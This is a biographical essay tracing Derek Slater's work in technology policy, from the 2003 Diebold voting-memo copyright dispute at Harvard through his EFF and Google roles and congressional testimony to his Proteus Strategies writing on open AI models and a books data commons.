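# Derek Slater's career in internet and AI policy

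## Early work in digital rights and the 2003 Diebold dispute

Derek Slater is an American technology policy strategist who has worked on copyright and internet regulation since the early 2000s. As an undergraduate, he did research at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society from about 2002. He graduated from Harvard College in January 2006 and became Activism Coordinator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that litigates and campaigns for civil liberties online. He worked on Google's public policy team from 2007 to 2022 and is now a founding partner of Proteus Strategies, a technology policy consultancy. Slater lists a bachelor's degree in government and no law degree, although he worked on copyright law from the start. The later part of this outline relies on his own website, *Derek Slater*. His Lawfare contributor page, also titled *Derek Slater*,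 repeats much of the website word for word, so it is not an independent source. Newspaper reports and Berkman records provide a check on the website's account of the Harvard years.

In January 2003 Slater started a blog, *A Copyfighter's Musings*, centered on the question "what is the best possible policy for copyright in the digital age?" He wanted to know how to protect fair use, whether it could survive alongside strong copy protection, and whether to leave the matter to the market. Later that year he became involved in a copyright dispute himself.

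### Fair use and notice and takedown

Copyright gives the author of a work, or the author's employer, exclusive control over copying and distributing it. It applies automatically to almost anything a person writes down, including office e-mail, so it could cover the internal e-mail of a voting-machine company.

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work (factual works get less protection than fiction), how much of the work was copied, and the effect of the copying on the work's market. No single factor decides the case, so users often cannot be certain their copying is fair until a judge rules.

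Notice and takedown comes from a later statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which lets companies and universities that host other people's web pages avoid liability for what those people post. The copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the material, and the host is not liable if it removes the material. The user may then send a counter-notice denying infringement, and the host may restore the material within 10 to 14 days without liability, unless the owner has sued the user in the meantime. The host never has to decide whether the complaint is correct. To keep its immunity, a host also needs a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Under Harvard's policy, a student lost network access for a year after two violations.

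### What the memos said

Diebold, of North Canton, Ohio, made cash machines and had recently entered the voting machine business through an acquisition. By 2003, according to the Berkman Center's *Diebold vs. The Bloggers*, 37 states used its electronic voting machines. That July, a team led by Aviel Rubin, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, reported that anyone with a forged smart card could vote as often as they liked. Diebold pointed out that Rubin had a financial stake in a competitor.

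The memos came from a separate leak. In March 2003 a hacker used an employee's ID to copy internal announcements, software bulletins and e-mails going back to January 1999, and in August someone sent the archive to activists and a reporter at Wired News. The *Declaration of Wendy Seltzer* (2003), by an EFF lawyer, includes an Associated Press story that described the archive as some 13,000 pages of largely routine e-mail, software manuals and old voter files, with several items that seemed to raise security concerns.

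In one e-mail, a Diebold employee discussing a software patch that Georgia had not certified told technicians that most of the state's counties "probably don't care whether they're using a certified release or not." With auditors waiting, another employee asked why one precinct had given Al Gore minus 16,022 votes, a message that a Swarthmore student read to The Amherst Student for *Diebold wants internal memos concealed* (2003). The Harvard Crimson reported in *Diebold Won't Sue Students* (2003) that an employee warned a colleague in April 1999 not to expect a fix before the election, "since it is tomorrow." None of this is evidence that anyone rigged a count, and Rubin himself dismissed claims that Diebold had designed its software for fraud. The e-mails do suggest that the company knew of faults close to elections and that some of its staff took certification lightly. Diebold would not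 discuss the contents, and although it claimed copyright in the documents, a spokesman said that its legal letters did not mean they were authentic.

### Slater's dispute with Harvard

Two students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania posted the whole archive. When the college told them on October 22 to take it down, they and their allies passed the files from student to student and campus to campus. By the end of the month, at least 87 people had posted the memos or links to them.

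On October 27, Slater joined in with a blog post, *Copyright and the University* (2003), in which he published a letter of protest to Swarthmore and linked to a copy of the memos on his own Harvard account. He criticized the colleges more than Diebold. He argued that fear had led Swarthmore to put a copyright complaint ahead of a university's basic purpose of sheltering serious debate, and had also produced Harvard's new repeat-offender policy. He wanted somebody to write a manual on exactly what the law required of universities, so that they would stop doing more than that.

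David Zhou's *Student Accused of Violating Copyrights*, in the Crimson, reported that four days later, on October 31, Harvard sent Slater a cease-and-desist letter and disabled access to the files after a complaint from Diebold. Slater had to persuade the university that he had not infringed, or receive the first of his two strikes. He knew of no formal procedure for this, and nobody had set a hearing date.

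John Palfrey, the Berkman Center's executive director, set out Slater's fair use defense for the newspaper. He argued that Slater had posted the memos for an academic purpose and not for money, that the documents were factual, and that posting them could not have hurt their market because Diebold never meant to sell them. Palfrey was not a neutral judge, since Slater worked part-time at the center, but his argument on those three factors is a good one. The defense was weaker on the amount taken, because Slater had posted thousands of documents rather than a few excerpts with commentary. Earlier in October, Seltzer had addressed this point on behalf of another recipient of Diebold's letters, arguing that the memos contained little creative expression for copyright to protect. She added that if Diebold did lose sales of voting machines because of the memos, the cause would be what its own employees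 had written.

Diebold's lawyers made the opposing case in their *Memorandum in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. They argued that courts had held that copying an entire work weighs heavily against fair use, and that an author's right to decide when a work first appears normally outweighs a fair use claim. The e-mails, they said, were unpublished and stolen. They also complained that the Swarthmore students had offered no analysis of the memos, only the archive and a call for others to host it. Much of their argument against the students would also have applied to Slater's page.

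Harvard's general counsel decided in Slater's favor in late November, but accounts differ on how much the decision conceded. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Will Not Be Disciplined for Memos*, he was notified that the posting would not count as an infringement of network policies. Palfrey went further in *Know Your Copy-Rights*, writing that counsel had agreed with Slater about fair use. The Berkman Center's *Palfrey on DMCA and Diebold; Crimson Reports Slater's Story* says more cautiously that counsel acknowledged that Slater *believed* the posting was fair use. This cautious version is safer to rely on, because a university can decline to punish a student who acted on a reasonable belief without deciding that the belief was right, and only a court could have settled the legal question.

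The decision also did not restore the memos. To get them back online, Slater had to use the DMCA's procedure, which meant telling Harvard that he wanted the files restored and waiting ten days to see whether Diebold would sue. On November 24, Diebold told a federal court in California that it would not sue over the memos and would withdraw its notices, since the archive had already spread across the internet. The company did not concede that the postings were legal. In a letter to one host, its president wrote that they might still not qualify as fair use (Diebold Election Systems, 2003). Slater, who planned to frame Diebold's retraction, told the Crimson, "The students called their bluff by posting the documents."

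### Why the host removes first

Harvard took Slater's page down when it received a complaint and considered his defense about three weeks later. Hosts have an incentive to act in that order. A host may owe damages if it leaves material up and the complaint is sound, but it loses nothing by removing material over a baseless complaint, and the harm falls on the student. Complaints also take little effort to make. In a typical letter, Diebold (2003) asserted that it owned the copyright in correspondence stolen from its computer and that the web pages infringed it. Ren Bucholz of EFF (2003), in *Voting for Fair Use*, summed up the result as "censor first, ask questions later." Palfrey disliked the outcome as much as Bucholz did, but thought that Harvard had acted reasonably in protecting itself.

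Other cases from the same weeks show that complaints, rather than the content itself, triggered removal. A second Harvard student, Eleanor Luey, posted the memos on her university site and heard from neither Diebold nor Harvard. At MIT, two students had to remove their copies after a letter arrived, while a third student's copy stayed up. Some institutions acted without receiving a letter. Diebold's lawyers noted that they had sent no notice about the Swarthmore pair's site and that the college had acted on its own. Elizabeth Rader (2003), in *goodbye, ears...now I've heard everything*, relayed Slater's report that Johns Hopkins was still blocking the memos, although it had never received a letter and knew that Diebold was withdrawing the letters it had sent elsewhere. Slater had complained in October about this excessive caution, which the DMCA did not require.

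Diebold's lawyers called the notice-and-takedown procedure streamlined and practical, and they had a point, because hosts cannot check everything their users post and copyright owners cannot sue every user. The lawyers also argued that counter-notices protect people who post lawfully. Slater's experience partly undercuts that argument. He did get a remedy, but unlike most students, he had a part-time job researching digital copyright and the head of a Harvard law center arguing for him. Palfrey observed that many students did not know a defense existed.

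Slater was not a party to the resulting lawsuit. The two Swarthmore students sued Diebold together with Online Policy Group, a nonprofit internet provider that had refused to remove links to the memos. In September 2004, Judge Jeremy Fogel held that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented that the plaintiffs had infringed its copyright, as EFF announced in *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling*. Diebold then agreed to pay $125,000 in damages and fees, according to EFF's *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages*. The passage EFF quoted from the ruling concerns the parts of the archive about possible technical problems with the machines, so it does not establish that posting every page was fair use.

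### Digital music and the move to EFF

Slater was the first undergraduate to hold a student fellowship at the Berkman Center, according to his blog and Lucy Caldwell's Crimson article *Online Playlists May Kill Radiostar* (2005). The center's spokeswoman said that callers, including professors, had phoned the law school asking for "Professor Slater." Most of his work at the center was about music. He contributed to a June 2004 case study of Apple's iTunes store and was a lead author of *Content and Control* (January 2005), which examined how different copyright policies might affect online business models for music and film.

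Slater wrote the best documented of these papers with Michael McGuire of the research firm Gartner and presented it in December 2005. They argued that the fight over illegal downloading had given all sharing a bad name. Even if piracy vanished, they thought, record companies would still have good reason to let fans publish playlists, make radio-style shows and pass songs on under license, because such recommendations sell music and lead listeners to less familiar artists. The writer David Weinberger published his notes on Slater's talk about the study as *[Berkman] Derek Slater* on Joho the Blog. About half of the 435 people surveyed listened to playlists at least once a week, and half said they were hearing a greater variety of music. Only about a quarter thought the ability to share was a valuable part of a music service.

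Slater and McGuire predicted that sharing tools would drive a quarter of online music transactions by 2010. The survey was weak evidence for this because its respondents were early adopters of online music services. When Weinberger asked whether sharing whole songs changed what people bought, Slater said the study had not focused on that question and had found nothing conclusive.

As an intern at EFF, Slater wrote *The Customer Is Always Wrong*, a guide for the wider public to digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that restrict what a buyer can do with a file. EFF published it in September 2005, and it covered the music stores of Apple, Microsoft, Real and Napster. Boing Boing's *EFF layperson's guide to crippling DRM in music services* (2005) reprinted its central comparison, in which a record shop sells you a CD, then comes to your door months later and swaps it for one that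 won't play in your car. Apple had reserved the right to do much the same with songs it had already sold, and had used that right in April 2004. In the press release *EFF's New Guide to Digital Music Services Reveals the Truth About DRM*, Slater added that the DMCA made things worse because customers who broke a lock for a legal purpose could still be liable.

As Activism Coordinator from early 2006, he wrote action alerts and blog posts, organized EFF's members and helped them reach legislators and regulators. Copyright remained his main subject. In EFF's *Coalition Letter Opposing SIRA* (2006), he publicized a letter to two congressmen against a music licensing bill, the Section 115 Reform Act. Its signatories included law librarians, the telephone company BellSouth and the consumer electronics trade association. His later campaigns also involved both public-interest groups and businesses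 with their own stake in looser copyright rules. A month later, in EFF's *LA Times: "We Aren't All Pirates"* (2006), he praised a newspaper editorial against the broadcast and audio flags, proposals to make digital televisions and radios obey copy-control signals. He also wrote about surveillance. His June 30, 2006 post for EFF discussed a USA Today report in which members of the congressional intelligence committees said officials had told them that AT&T took part in the National Security Agency's spying program. By September 2007, when he updated the introduction to his blog, Slater was a policy analyst at Google.

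## Google's public policy team, 2007 to 2022

Slater joined Google in 2007 as a policy analyst on copyright and telecommunications. He later became a senior analyst and then global lead for media and telecommunications policy. He then became head of policy strategy and campaigns for Google Fiber, the company's home internet service. According to a biography published by the technology research firm Constellation Research, he spent eight years on the policy strategy team, which dates his move to Google Fiber to about 2015.

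For his last three years at Google, until 2022, Slater was Global Director of Information Policy and led a team that advised the company on access to information, content regulation and online safety. He held that title by May 28, 2019, the date for which the *ETHI Committee Report* of a Canadian House of Commons committee lists him as a witness. Official records document this job well, but the accounts of his part in the earlier campaigns come from his biographies.

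### Measurement Lab

Measurement Lab, which Google and a group of network researchers started in 2009, runs public servers for testing internet connections. Each test measures how fast data moves between a customer's computer and one of these servers. The servers are outside the customer's internet provider, so the result shows how well the provider connects people to the wider internet. Some early tools also checked for signs that a provider was slowing one kind of traffic, as Comcast had done with file sharing in 2007. The project publishes its data so that outsiders can analyze it.

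In his National Academies biography, *Derek Slater*, Slater claims to have "helped" launch the project with the researchers and Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols who worked at Google. The company had its own reasons to want such data, since evidence that providers were interfering with traffic would have helped its case for net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. Slater worked on that policy too.

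### The Stop Online Piracy Act

Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in October 2011 to deal with foreign piracy sites that US courts could not easily reach. The bill would have let the Attorney General obtain orders requiring internet providers to block such a site, search engines to stop linking to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. The first version also let copyright owners send notices directly to the payment and advertising companies, which had five days to cut the site off unless the site objected. Such a notice could have stopped an entire site's income, a much broader effect than that of Diebold's notice to Harvard, which had removed some files from one student's page.

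On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day, while Google covered its logo with a black bar and asked visitors to sign a petition. Smith shelved the bill two days later.

On his website, Slater describes leading efforts to bring start-ups and internet users into the debate, partly through an online platform that launched during the campaign. Constellation Research credits him with developing Google Take Action, the company's tool for organizing supporters. According to a later biography, he also worked with venture capitalists and civil society groups. The campaign had many organizers, including his former employer EFF, and none of these accounts describes him as running it.

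### Whose interest copyright exceptions serve

Copyright scholars have objected that Google's case for looser copyright also served its own business. A search engine has to copy web pages to index them, and YouTube could hardly operate if it were liable for every infringing upload. Google therefore depended on exceptions such as fair use and on the DMCA's protection for hosts. It argued in submissions to the British, Irish and Australian governments and to the European Union that such rules encourage innovation. US courts accepted its fair use defenses for stored copies of web pages, thumbnail images and Google Books.

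Scholars have criticized the terms of the copyright debate as well as Google's self-interest. Google's opponents in film and music said that strong copyright gives people an economic incentive to create, and Google answered that weaker copyright gives companies room to innovate. Both sides treated culture mainly as a market, with little attention to who gets to make it, whether people share fairly in it, or whether governments should support it in other ways.

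One reply is that Google's arguments could serve the company and still be right, because users gain from the same exceptions. Slater himself had relied on fair use as a student with nothing to sell, and anyone who uses a search engine benefits from its right to make an index. With Google involved, governments also heard from a well-funded opponent of the entertainment industry, which had dominated earlier copyright debates.

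The reply is weaker where Google's own systems decided what users could do. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners, who can block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. In April 2010 a commenter on Google's public policy blog told Slater that this trampled on fair use, because YouTube and a media company could make money from a lawful parody while its creator got nothing. Another commenter answered that people could ask YouTube to correct mistakes, but users still had to object after the system had acted, much as Slater had to do at Harvard.

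After leaving Google, Slater gave his personal views in the essay *The evolving shape of "The Copyright Wars"*. Like Google, he still opposed making platforms pay news publishers for links, and he argued that Australia's bargaining law had quickly produced money for News Corp but had, at best, mixed results for smaller publishers. But he warned that big platforms might buy political favor through special deals with chosen publishers, and might later support regulation that burdened their smaller competitors. He listed better ways to help journalism, such as public funding and the writer Cory Doctorow's proposal to restructure the advertising market, including Google's part of it.

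### The Nashville and San Francisco broadband laws

Google Fiber competed with AT&T and Comcast, and to reach customers it often needed access to poles and buildings that other companies controlled. According to Slater's website, he mobilized support for local laws in Nashville and San Francisco, "which later became the basis for federal action." The history of the two laws only partly supports this.

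Before a company can hang a new cable on a utility pole, somebody usually has to move the cables already there. In Nashville, each company with cables on the pole could send its own crew in turn, so one slow company could delay the work for months. In September 2016 the city council passed a "one touch make ready" ordinance, which let the new company hire one approved crew to move everyone's cables in a single visit.

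AT&T and Comcast sued, and in November 2017 a federal judge struck down the ordinance. She held that federal rules overrode it for poles owned by AT&T and other private companies. She also held that the council had exceeded its powers under the city charter by applying it to the city's electric utility, which owned most of the poles.

In August 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted its own one-touch rule for simple jobs, so the method Google Fiber had backed in Nashville became federal policy even though the city's ordinance was void. Nashville was probably not the basis for that policy, since Louisville had passed a similar ordinance months earlier and won in court. The federal rule did little for Nashville, because the FCC's pole rules do not cover poles owned by cities.

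San Francisco's ordinance, passed in December 2016, dealt with apartment buildings whose owners let in only one or two internet providers. It stopped owners from refusing a tenant's chosen provider and let that provider pay to use the building's existing wiring. Google Fiber had recently bought Webpass, which served apartment buildings in the city.

In July 2019 the FCC voted to override San Francisco's ordinance to the extent that it required providers to share wires already in use. The rest of the ordinance remained in force. In 2022 the FCC addressed the same problem by banning some exclusive deals between landlords and providers, but it did not adopt the city's rule that tenants could bring in a provider of their choice.

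According to his essay biography, the Coalition for Local Internet Choice also named Slater its Private Sector Champion in 2016 for this and other work.

### The House hearing of June 2019

On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook. Copies of the video spread faster than the platforms could remove them. On June 26, the House Committee on Homeland Security questioned Slater alongside Monika Bickert of Facebook, Nick Pickles of Twitter and Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union. Slater represented Google and stated company policy in his answers.

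*Written Testimony of Derek Slater* (2019) describes how YouTube enforced its rules. Software compared each new upload with videos that had already broken the rules and sent similar ones to a human reviewer. If the reviewer removed a video, the system stored its digital fingerprint to block further copies. A separate team watched for new kinds of harmful material. Approved outside groups and governments could report videos in bulk, but YouTube made the final decision.

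The rules banned terrorist recruitment, incitement and the glorification of violence. YouTube had recently extended its hate speech policy to videos claiming that one group's superiority justified discrimination, and to denials of well-documented violent events such as the Holocaust. For misinformation, Slater put more weight on ranking reliable sources higher and linking to background information than on removing content.

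He gave these figures:

- In the first quarter of 2019, YouTube removed more than 8 million videos of all kinds. Software had flagged over 75 percent of them first, and most of those came down before anyone had watched them.
- In the same quarter, staff reviewed more than 1 million suspected terrorist videos and found that about 90,000 broke the terrorism policy.
- Over six months, YouTube removed more than 90 percent of the violent extremist videos it took down before any person had flagged them. Of those, 88 percent had fewer than ten views.

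The figures support Slater's claim that software found most of what YouTube removed. They do not show how much YouTube missed, because every percentage is a share of the videos it caught. The Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism and other bigotry, made a similar objection in a statement to the committee. It pointed out that the companies chose their own measures, that nobody independent checked them, and that the measures could not show how much hate a platform contained. Slater also described the number of videos removed as a fraction of a percent of YouTube's total views, but comparing videos with views reveals little about how common harmful videos were.

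The terrorism figures do support using human reviewers. More than nine in ten of the suspected videos did not break the terrorism policy, so a system that deleted every suspected video would have removed many permitted ones. After the Christchurch attack, when new videos of it were arriving as fast as one per second, YouTube accepted such mistakes and rejected clips automatically, without waiting for a person to check whether they were news reports.

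Slater said that Google had "invested heavily in machines and people," but he gave no budget or number of reviewers. The only figure for YouTube in the hearing record comes from the Anti-Defamation League, which cited the company's late 2017 announcement that it was increasing its reviewers to 10,000. When Representative Mark Walker asked what "robust training" meant, Slater said that reviewers studied written materials before they started and that managers checked their work.

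### The hardest questions

The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, began with a doctored video that made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. Facebook and Twitter had left it up. Slater said that YouTube had removed it under its policy on deceptive practices, an answer that pleased Representative Val Demings. Strossen took the different results at three companies with much the same commitments as evidence that such rules are too subjective to apply consistently.

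Republicans concentrated on political bias. The conservative group Project Veritas had just released a secretly recorded video in which a Google executive, Jen Gennai, talked about "preventing the next Trump situation." Slater replied that the remarks were out of context and that no employee could manipulate search results to suit a political ideology. Mike Rogers, the committee's senior Republican, said he had quoted complete, unedited statements. John Katko asked whether Slater had ever heard of anyone at Google altering content out of political bias, and Slater said he had not.

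Slater had denied that an individual employee could tilt search results, but Debbie Lesko asked whether Google might adjust them on purpose. She read from what Project Veritas presented as an internal Google document. It described an image search for "CEOs" that showed mostly men as possible "algorithmic unfairness," even if the results were accurate, and suggested that the company might sometimes intervene. Slater said he did not know the slide and described the public guidelines for the people who rate search results. Lesko told him he had not answered her question.

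Slater did better when members asked about particular decisions. Lesko and Clay Higgins complained that YouTube had restricted videos from Prager University, a conservative channel. Slater explained that the restriction applied only to viewers who had turned on an optional filter, and that the filter also hid some videos from *The Daily Show*. He did less well with Van Taylor, who asked several times what Google would do if a terrorist group used Gmail. Slater first talked about cooperating with the police, then said that Google would close an account "under the appropriate circumstances." Taylor called the answer "a little opaque."

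### What Thompson and Rose objected to

Thompson opened the hearing by complaining that the companies had not given satisfactory answers since a briefing in March. Afterwards, he said, "They're going to have to do more," according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Tech giants pressed in House hearing on policing extremist content*.

Max Rose had a more specific complaint. Two months earlier he had written to the companies to ask how much they spent on screening for terrorist content and how many people did the work. They had replied that giving numbers would oversimplify the matter, because software did part of the job, and that they were working together on the problem through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had set up the forum in 2017 to share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos and images.

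Rose asked whether the forum had any full-time employees or an office. It had neither, and he pointed out that the Adhesive and Sealant Council, a trade association in Maryland, had an office and five full-time staff. He accused the companies of "technocratic, libertarian elitism" while people were being killed, and called the forum "a joke of an association." Slater mostly said he had nothing to add to his colleagues' answers, although Google had chaired the forum for the previous year and a half.

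Staff and offices are a crude measure of a data-sharing system, and each company had its own employees working on it. But other evidence from the hearing supports Rose. Thompson noted that the platforms' software had failed to recognize slightly altered copies of the Christchurch video, and Pickles conceded that the forum's shared system did not yet cover hate groups. In later written answers, Strossen argued that the companies published too little about the forum for outsiders to judge whether it worked or how much lawful speech it removed.

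Lauren Underwood asked Slater what share of viewers clicked on the background links that YouTube placed beside conspiracy videos, and whether YouTube checked the Wikipedia articles it linked to. He agreed to reply in writing. The official transcript, *Examining Social Media Companies' Efforts to Counter On-line Terror Content and Misinformation* (2020), prints 14 written questions and sub-questions to Slater, including Underwood's, each with a note that no response had arrived by the time of publication. Google may have replied later. Facebook's and Twitter's answers appear in full.

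### Testimony to the Senate and the UK Parliament

Slater testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on September 18, 2019, at a hearing on *Mass Violence, Extremism, and Digital Responsibility*. The companies again emphasized their technology, and Slater reported that software had been the first to flag 87 percent of the 9 million videos YouTube removed in the second quarter, up from just over 75 percent in the first quarter.

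In Britain, Google faced the same complaint about incomplete answers. Another Google representative had given evidence to a parliamentary committee on April 30, 2020, about false claims about Covid-19. *Twitter, Facebook and Google recalled to Parliament*, a UK Parliament notice, reports that the committee's chair, Julian Knight, criticized all three companies for a lack of "clarity and openness." On May 19, the committee wrote to Google, listing subjects that still needed detailed answers, including recommendation systems and advertisements on conspiracy websites.

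Slater and Leslie Miller, YouTube's vice-president for government affairs, gave oral evidence on June 4. On June 19 they sent the committee a follow-up letter, which Parliament published in July.

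## Proteus Strategies and the case for open and public AI

Slater founded Proteus Strategies with Betsy Masiello, another former member of Google's policy team. Masiello led policy work on privacy and economic impact at Google. She then became senior director of public policy at Uber and later vice-president of public policy at Juul Labs, the e-cigarette company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Betsy Masiello*. No public record gives the firm's founding date, but Slater left Google in 2022, and he and Masiello signed an article as the firm's founding partners on June 16, 2023.

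They called Proteus a "boutique tech policy strategy and advocacy firm," and Slater's website advertises much the same skills. Slater himself has consulted for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and the only client on record for either him or Proteus. The disclosure accompanies a16z's 2026 interview *AI's Data Access Question*, which was not part of any paid work, and gives no dates, subject or fee for the consulting.

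The connection matters because a16z's policy positions overlap with Slater's. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, two of its policy staff, Perault and McCune (2025), argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models, and should keep open source AI open. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) proposed a government-backed "Open Data Commons" that start-ups could draw from. Slater had made similar proposals under his own name by 2023, and Perault's essay does not credit him. Slater may have influenced the firm, or they may have agreed independently.

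Slater has published on AI mostly in Tech Policy Press. His contributor page at Lawfare, a site about law and national security, has only his biography. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *Derek Slater* lists him as a member of the think tank's Trust & Safety Advisory Group. "Trust and safety" is the industry's term for dealing with abuse on online services, which was part of his last job at Google.

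### Do open models weaken large companies?

The makers of an open model release its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that other people can run and modify it. Some also release the code and the training data. In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, published in June 2023, Slater and Masiello (2023) wrote that policy could affect whether a few large companies controlled AI. Some people were confident that such control was inevitable because models cost so much to build, and others were confident that open models would break the large companies' hold. Slater and Masiello thought either prediction could turn out wrong.

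They took open models seriously as competition. Developers had already adapted Meta's LLaMA to run on phones and other cheap devices, and a research council in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon 40B, which performed about as well as many closed models. If enough models like these became available, language models might become a commodity, with no maker holding a lasting advantage.

The history of software made the two former Google employees cautious. Mozilla's open source browser, Firefox, had improved browsers and given people another choice, but most people still used one of a few products. Android was open source too, yet Google kept control of its development, and governments had brought antitrust cases over Google's conduct. Similarly, they expected companies to build businesses around open AI models, for instance by adapting them for customers, and thought a few companies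 might come to dominate.

Slater and Masiello also saw open models as harder to change than open source software, which a programmer can rewrite in any part. Someone who downloads an open model can train it a little further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, but cannot undo the choices its maker made in the main training run. Everyone who built on LLaMA was therefore limited by Meta's decisions. They thought real competition required smaller organizations to train their own models.

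GPT-4 had reportedly cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, and one estimate put the computing bill for running ChatGPT at $700,000 a day. Slater and Masiello contrasted this with BLOOM, a model that more than 1,000 researchers developed over a year. It could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took 117 days on a French public supercomputer, with a grant worth about €3 million. Slater and Masiello admitted that this was still a far larger effort than a garage start-up, and that BLOOM was not designed to compete with commercial products.

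The outcome depended on whether smaller developers' models would be good enough. If customers always want the best model, the company with the most money will probably win, but if most only need a certain standard, they may choose a cheaper model that meets it. Slater and Masiello left the question open, but noted that once several models are good enough, sellers compete on things like marketing. That could put small developers at a disadvantage, since large companies are usually better at reaching customers.

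They proposed three kinds of policy:

- **Open datasets.** Governments and others could support collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of some 4.5 billion web pages, and pay for data that the market neglects, such as text in languages other than English.
- **Public options.** These are a form of public AI, meaning models, data or computing power that governments provide or fund for public benefit. Britain had already committed £100 million to a public model, and the United States was planning a national research resource.
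- **Proportionate regulation.** Lawmakers could exempt developers below a certain size from some rules, or help all developers comply.

The article dealt only with competition, setting aside safety and liability for flaws in open models. That made the argument easier to follow, but governments have to consider all three together. According to a 2026 Lawfare article, security agencies will easily persuade political leaders to clamp down if nobody has prepared tests and standards for dangerous open releases. A ban on open models would end the competition that Slater and Masiello wanted to protect, so their case depends partly on the safety question they left out.

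By late 2026 the best open models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the strongest closed ones. They were still good enough for many purposes, which supports the more hopeful side of the 2023 article. It is less clear that power has moved to small developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a very large company, and people who build on Qwen inherit Alibaba's choices just as LLaMA's users inherited Meta's.

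David Atkinson is more skeptical in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025). Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas and was a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases open models. He argues that open models have not broken up the industry and should obey the same copyright, privacy and contract law as closed ones. He cites figures giving ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini about 87 percent of their market. He also points out that the combined value of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta rose from about $4.4 trillion in late 2022 to $11.6 trillion in November 2025.

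The market shares are better evidence than the valuations, which also reflect advertising, cloud computing and everything else these companies sell. Neither figure shows what would have happened without open models, which may have lowered prices or given customers a way to switch providers. Atkinson's list also includes OpenAI, valued at $500 billion by November 2025, so a newcomer could evidently grow very large, though OpenAI did so mostly with closed models.

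Atkinson's view of the likely shape of the market is close to Slater and Masiello's, and he also uses Android as an example. They differ less on regulation than it might seem. Atkinson opposes exempting models just because they are open, except for genuine noncommercial research under strict conditions. Slater and Masiello suggested exemptions based on size, but they also wanted adequate oversight of open models. Atkinson thinks open developers should use more public domain and properly licensed material, and by then Slater was trying to work out how they could get it.

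### A shared collection of books

In February 2024 Proteus held a series of workshops with Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free copyright licenses, and Open Future, a European think tank. They discussed a books data commons, a responsibly managed collection of digitized books that many AI developers could use for training. Two months later Tarkowski, Keller, Slater and Masiello (2024) set out the options in *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training*. They stressed that the views in the paper were their own and not those of the workshops.

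The workshops brought together librarians, copyright scholars and people who built AI models. The paper thanks ten participants by name, including staff of the Internet Archive and HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries that preserves digitized books. None of the ten is listed with a publisher or an authors' organization, although those groups had the most to lose. The list is incomplete, so others may have attended.

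The immediate background was Books3, a dataset of more than 170,000 books apparently taken from a website that lacked permission to distribute them all. Writers had cited it in lawsuits against AI companies. Tarkowski and his coauthors thought the scandal showed the need for a legitimate alternative.

Books offer several things that web pages often lack. Their length lets a model learn how an argument or story holds together over many pages. Even if a developer cuts a 900-page book into about 50 pieces and shuffles them before training, each piece is still longer than most web pages. Editors have usually checked the writing, and library records list the author and date. Books also cover centuries and many languages, while the web covers a few decades. These are sensible reasons to train on books, but the paper cites no experiment comparing models trained with and without them. It cites research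 on how reading affects human brains, which is weak evidence of how books affect AI models.

Access was very unequal. Google had scanned 40 million books, many of them from libraries, and the first 25 million had cost an estimated $400 million, or about $16 each. Few other organizations could afford that, and it would be wasteful for each to rescan the same books.

Money would not solve the problem of permission either. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and nobody actively manages the rights. There is no official register of owners, so a developer willing to pay often cannot find the owner. Buying e-books does not help much, because publishers' contracts often forbid this kind of use and breaking the software locks on the files is generally illegal. Slater complained about such locks in his 2005 guide to digital music.

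Tarkowski and colleagues described two ways to build the collection. One was to use only books in the public domain and books whose owners had already licensed them for free use. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, was planning such a dataset. Its earlier collection, The Pile, had included Books3, and copyright owners had sent notices to get it taken off various websites, much as Diebold had done with the memos. The safer approach would be cheap where someone had already scanned the books, but it would leave out most of what has ever been published. In the United States at the time, only books from before 1929 were certain to be in the public domain, and a model that learned mainly from these would pick up dated language and prejudices.

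The other way was to include copyrighted books and rely on fair use or similar exceptions in other countries. HathiTrust's research center already let scholars analyze more than 18 million volumes by computer, about 58 percent of them in copyright. Researchers worked on HathiTrust's servers, which stopped them from taking away the full text. A US appeals court had noted such security measures when it found HathiTrust's use fair. But the center's tools did not allow AI training, and Google's contracts restricted what HathiTrust could do with the scans. Anyone who tried this approach could expect expensive lawsuits and, if they lost, possibly billions of dollars in damages.

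The paper did not choose between the two, but it discussed how such a collection might work. If the collection required permission from every owner, it would be small. If it let owners opt out, most books would stay in, because most owners would never respond. That would suit developers, but it would also mean using the work of many people who had never heard of the collection. An opt-out would also raise awkward questions, such as who decides when an author and publisher disagree, or when a poetry anthology has dozens of owners.

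They also considered whether to open the collection to everyone or only to approved users, and whether to charge large companies. Some of the fees could pay for maintaining the collection, and workshop participants discussed a fund for writers. The paper acknowledged that a few large firms might still get most of the benefit.

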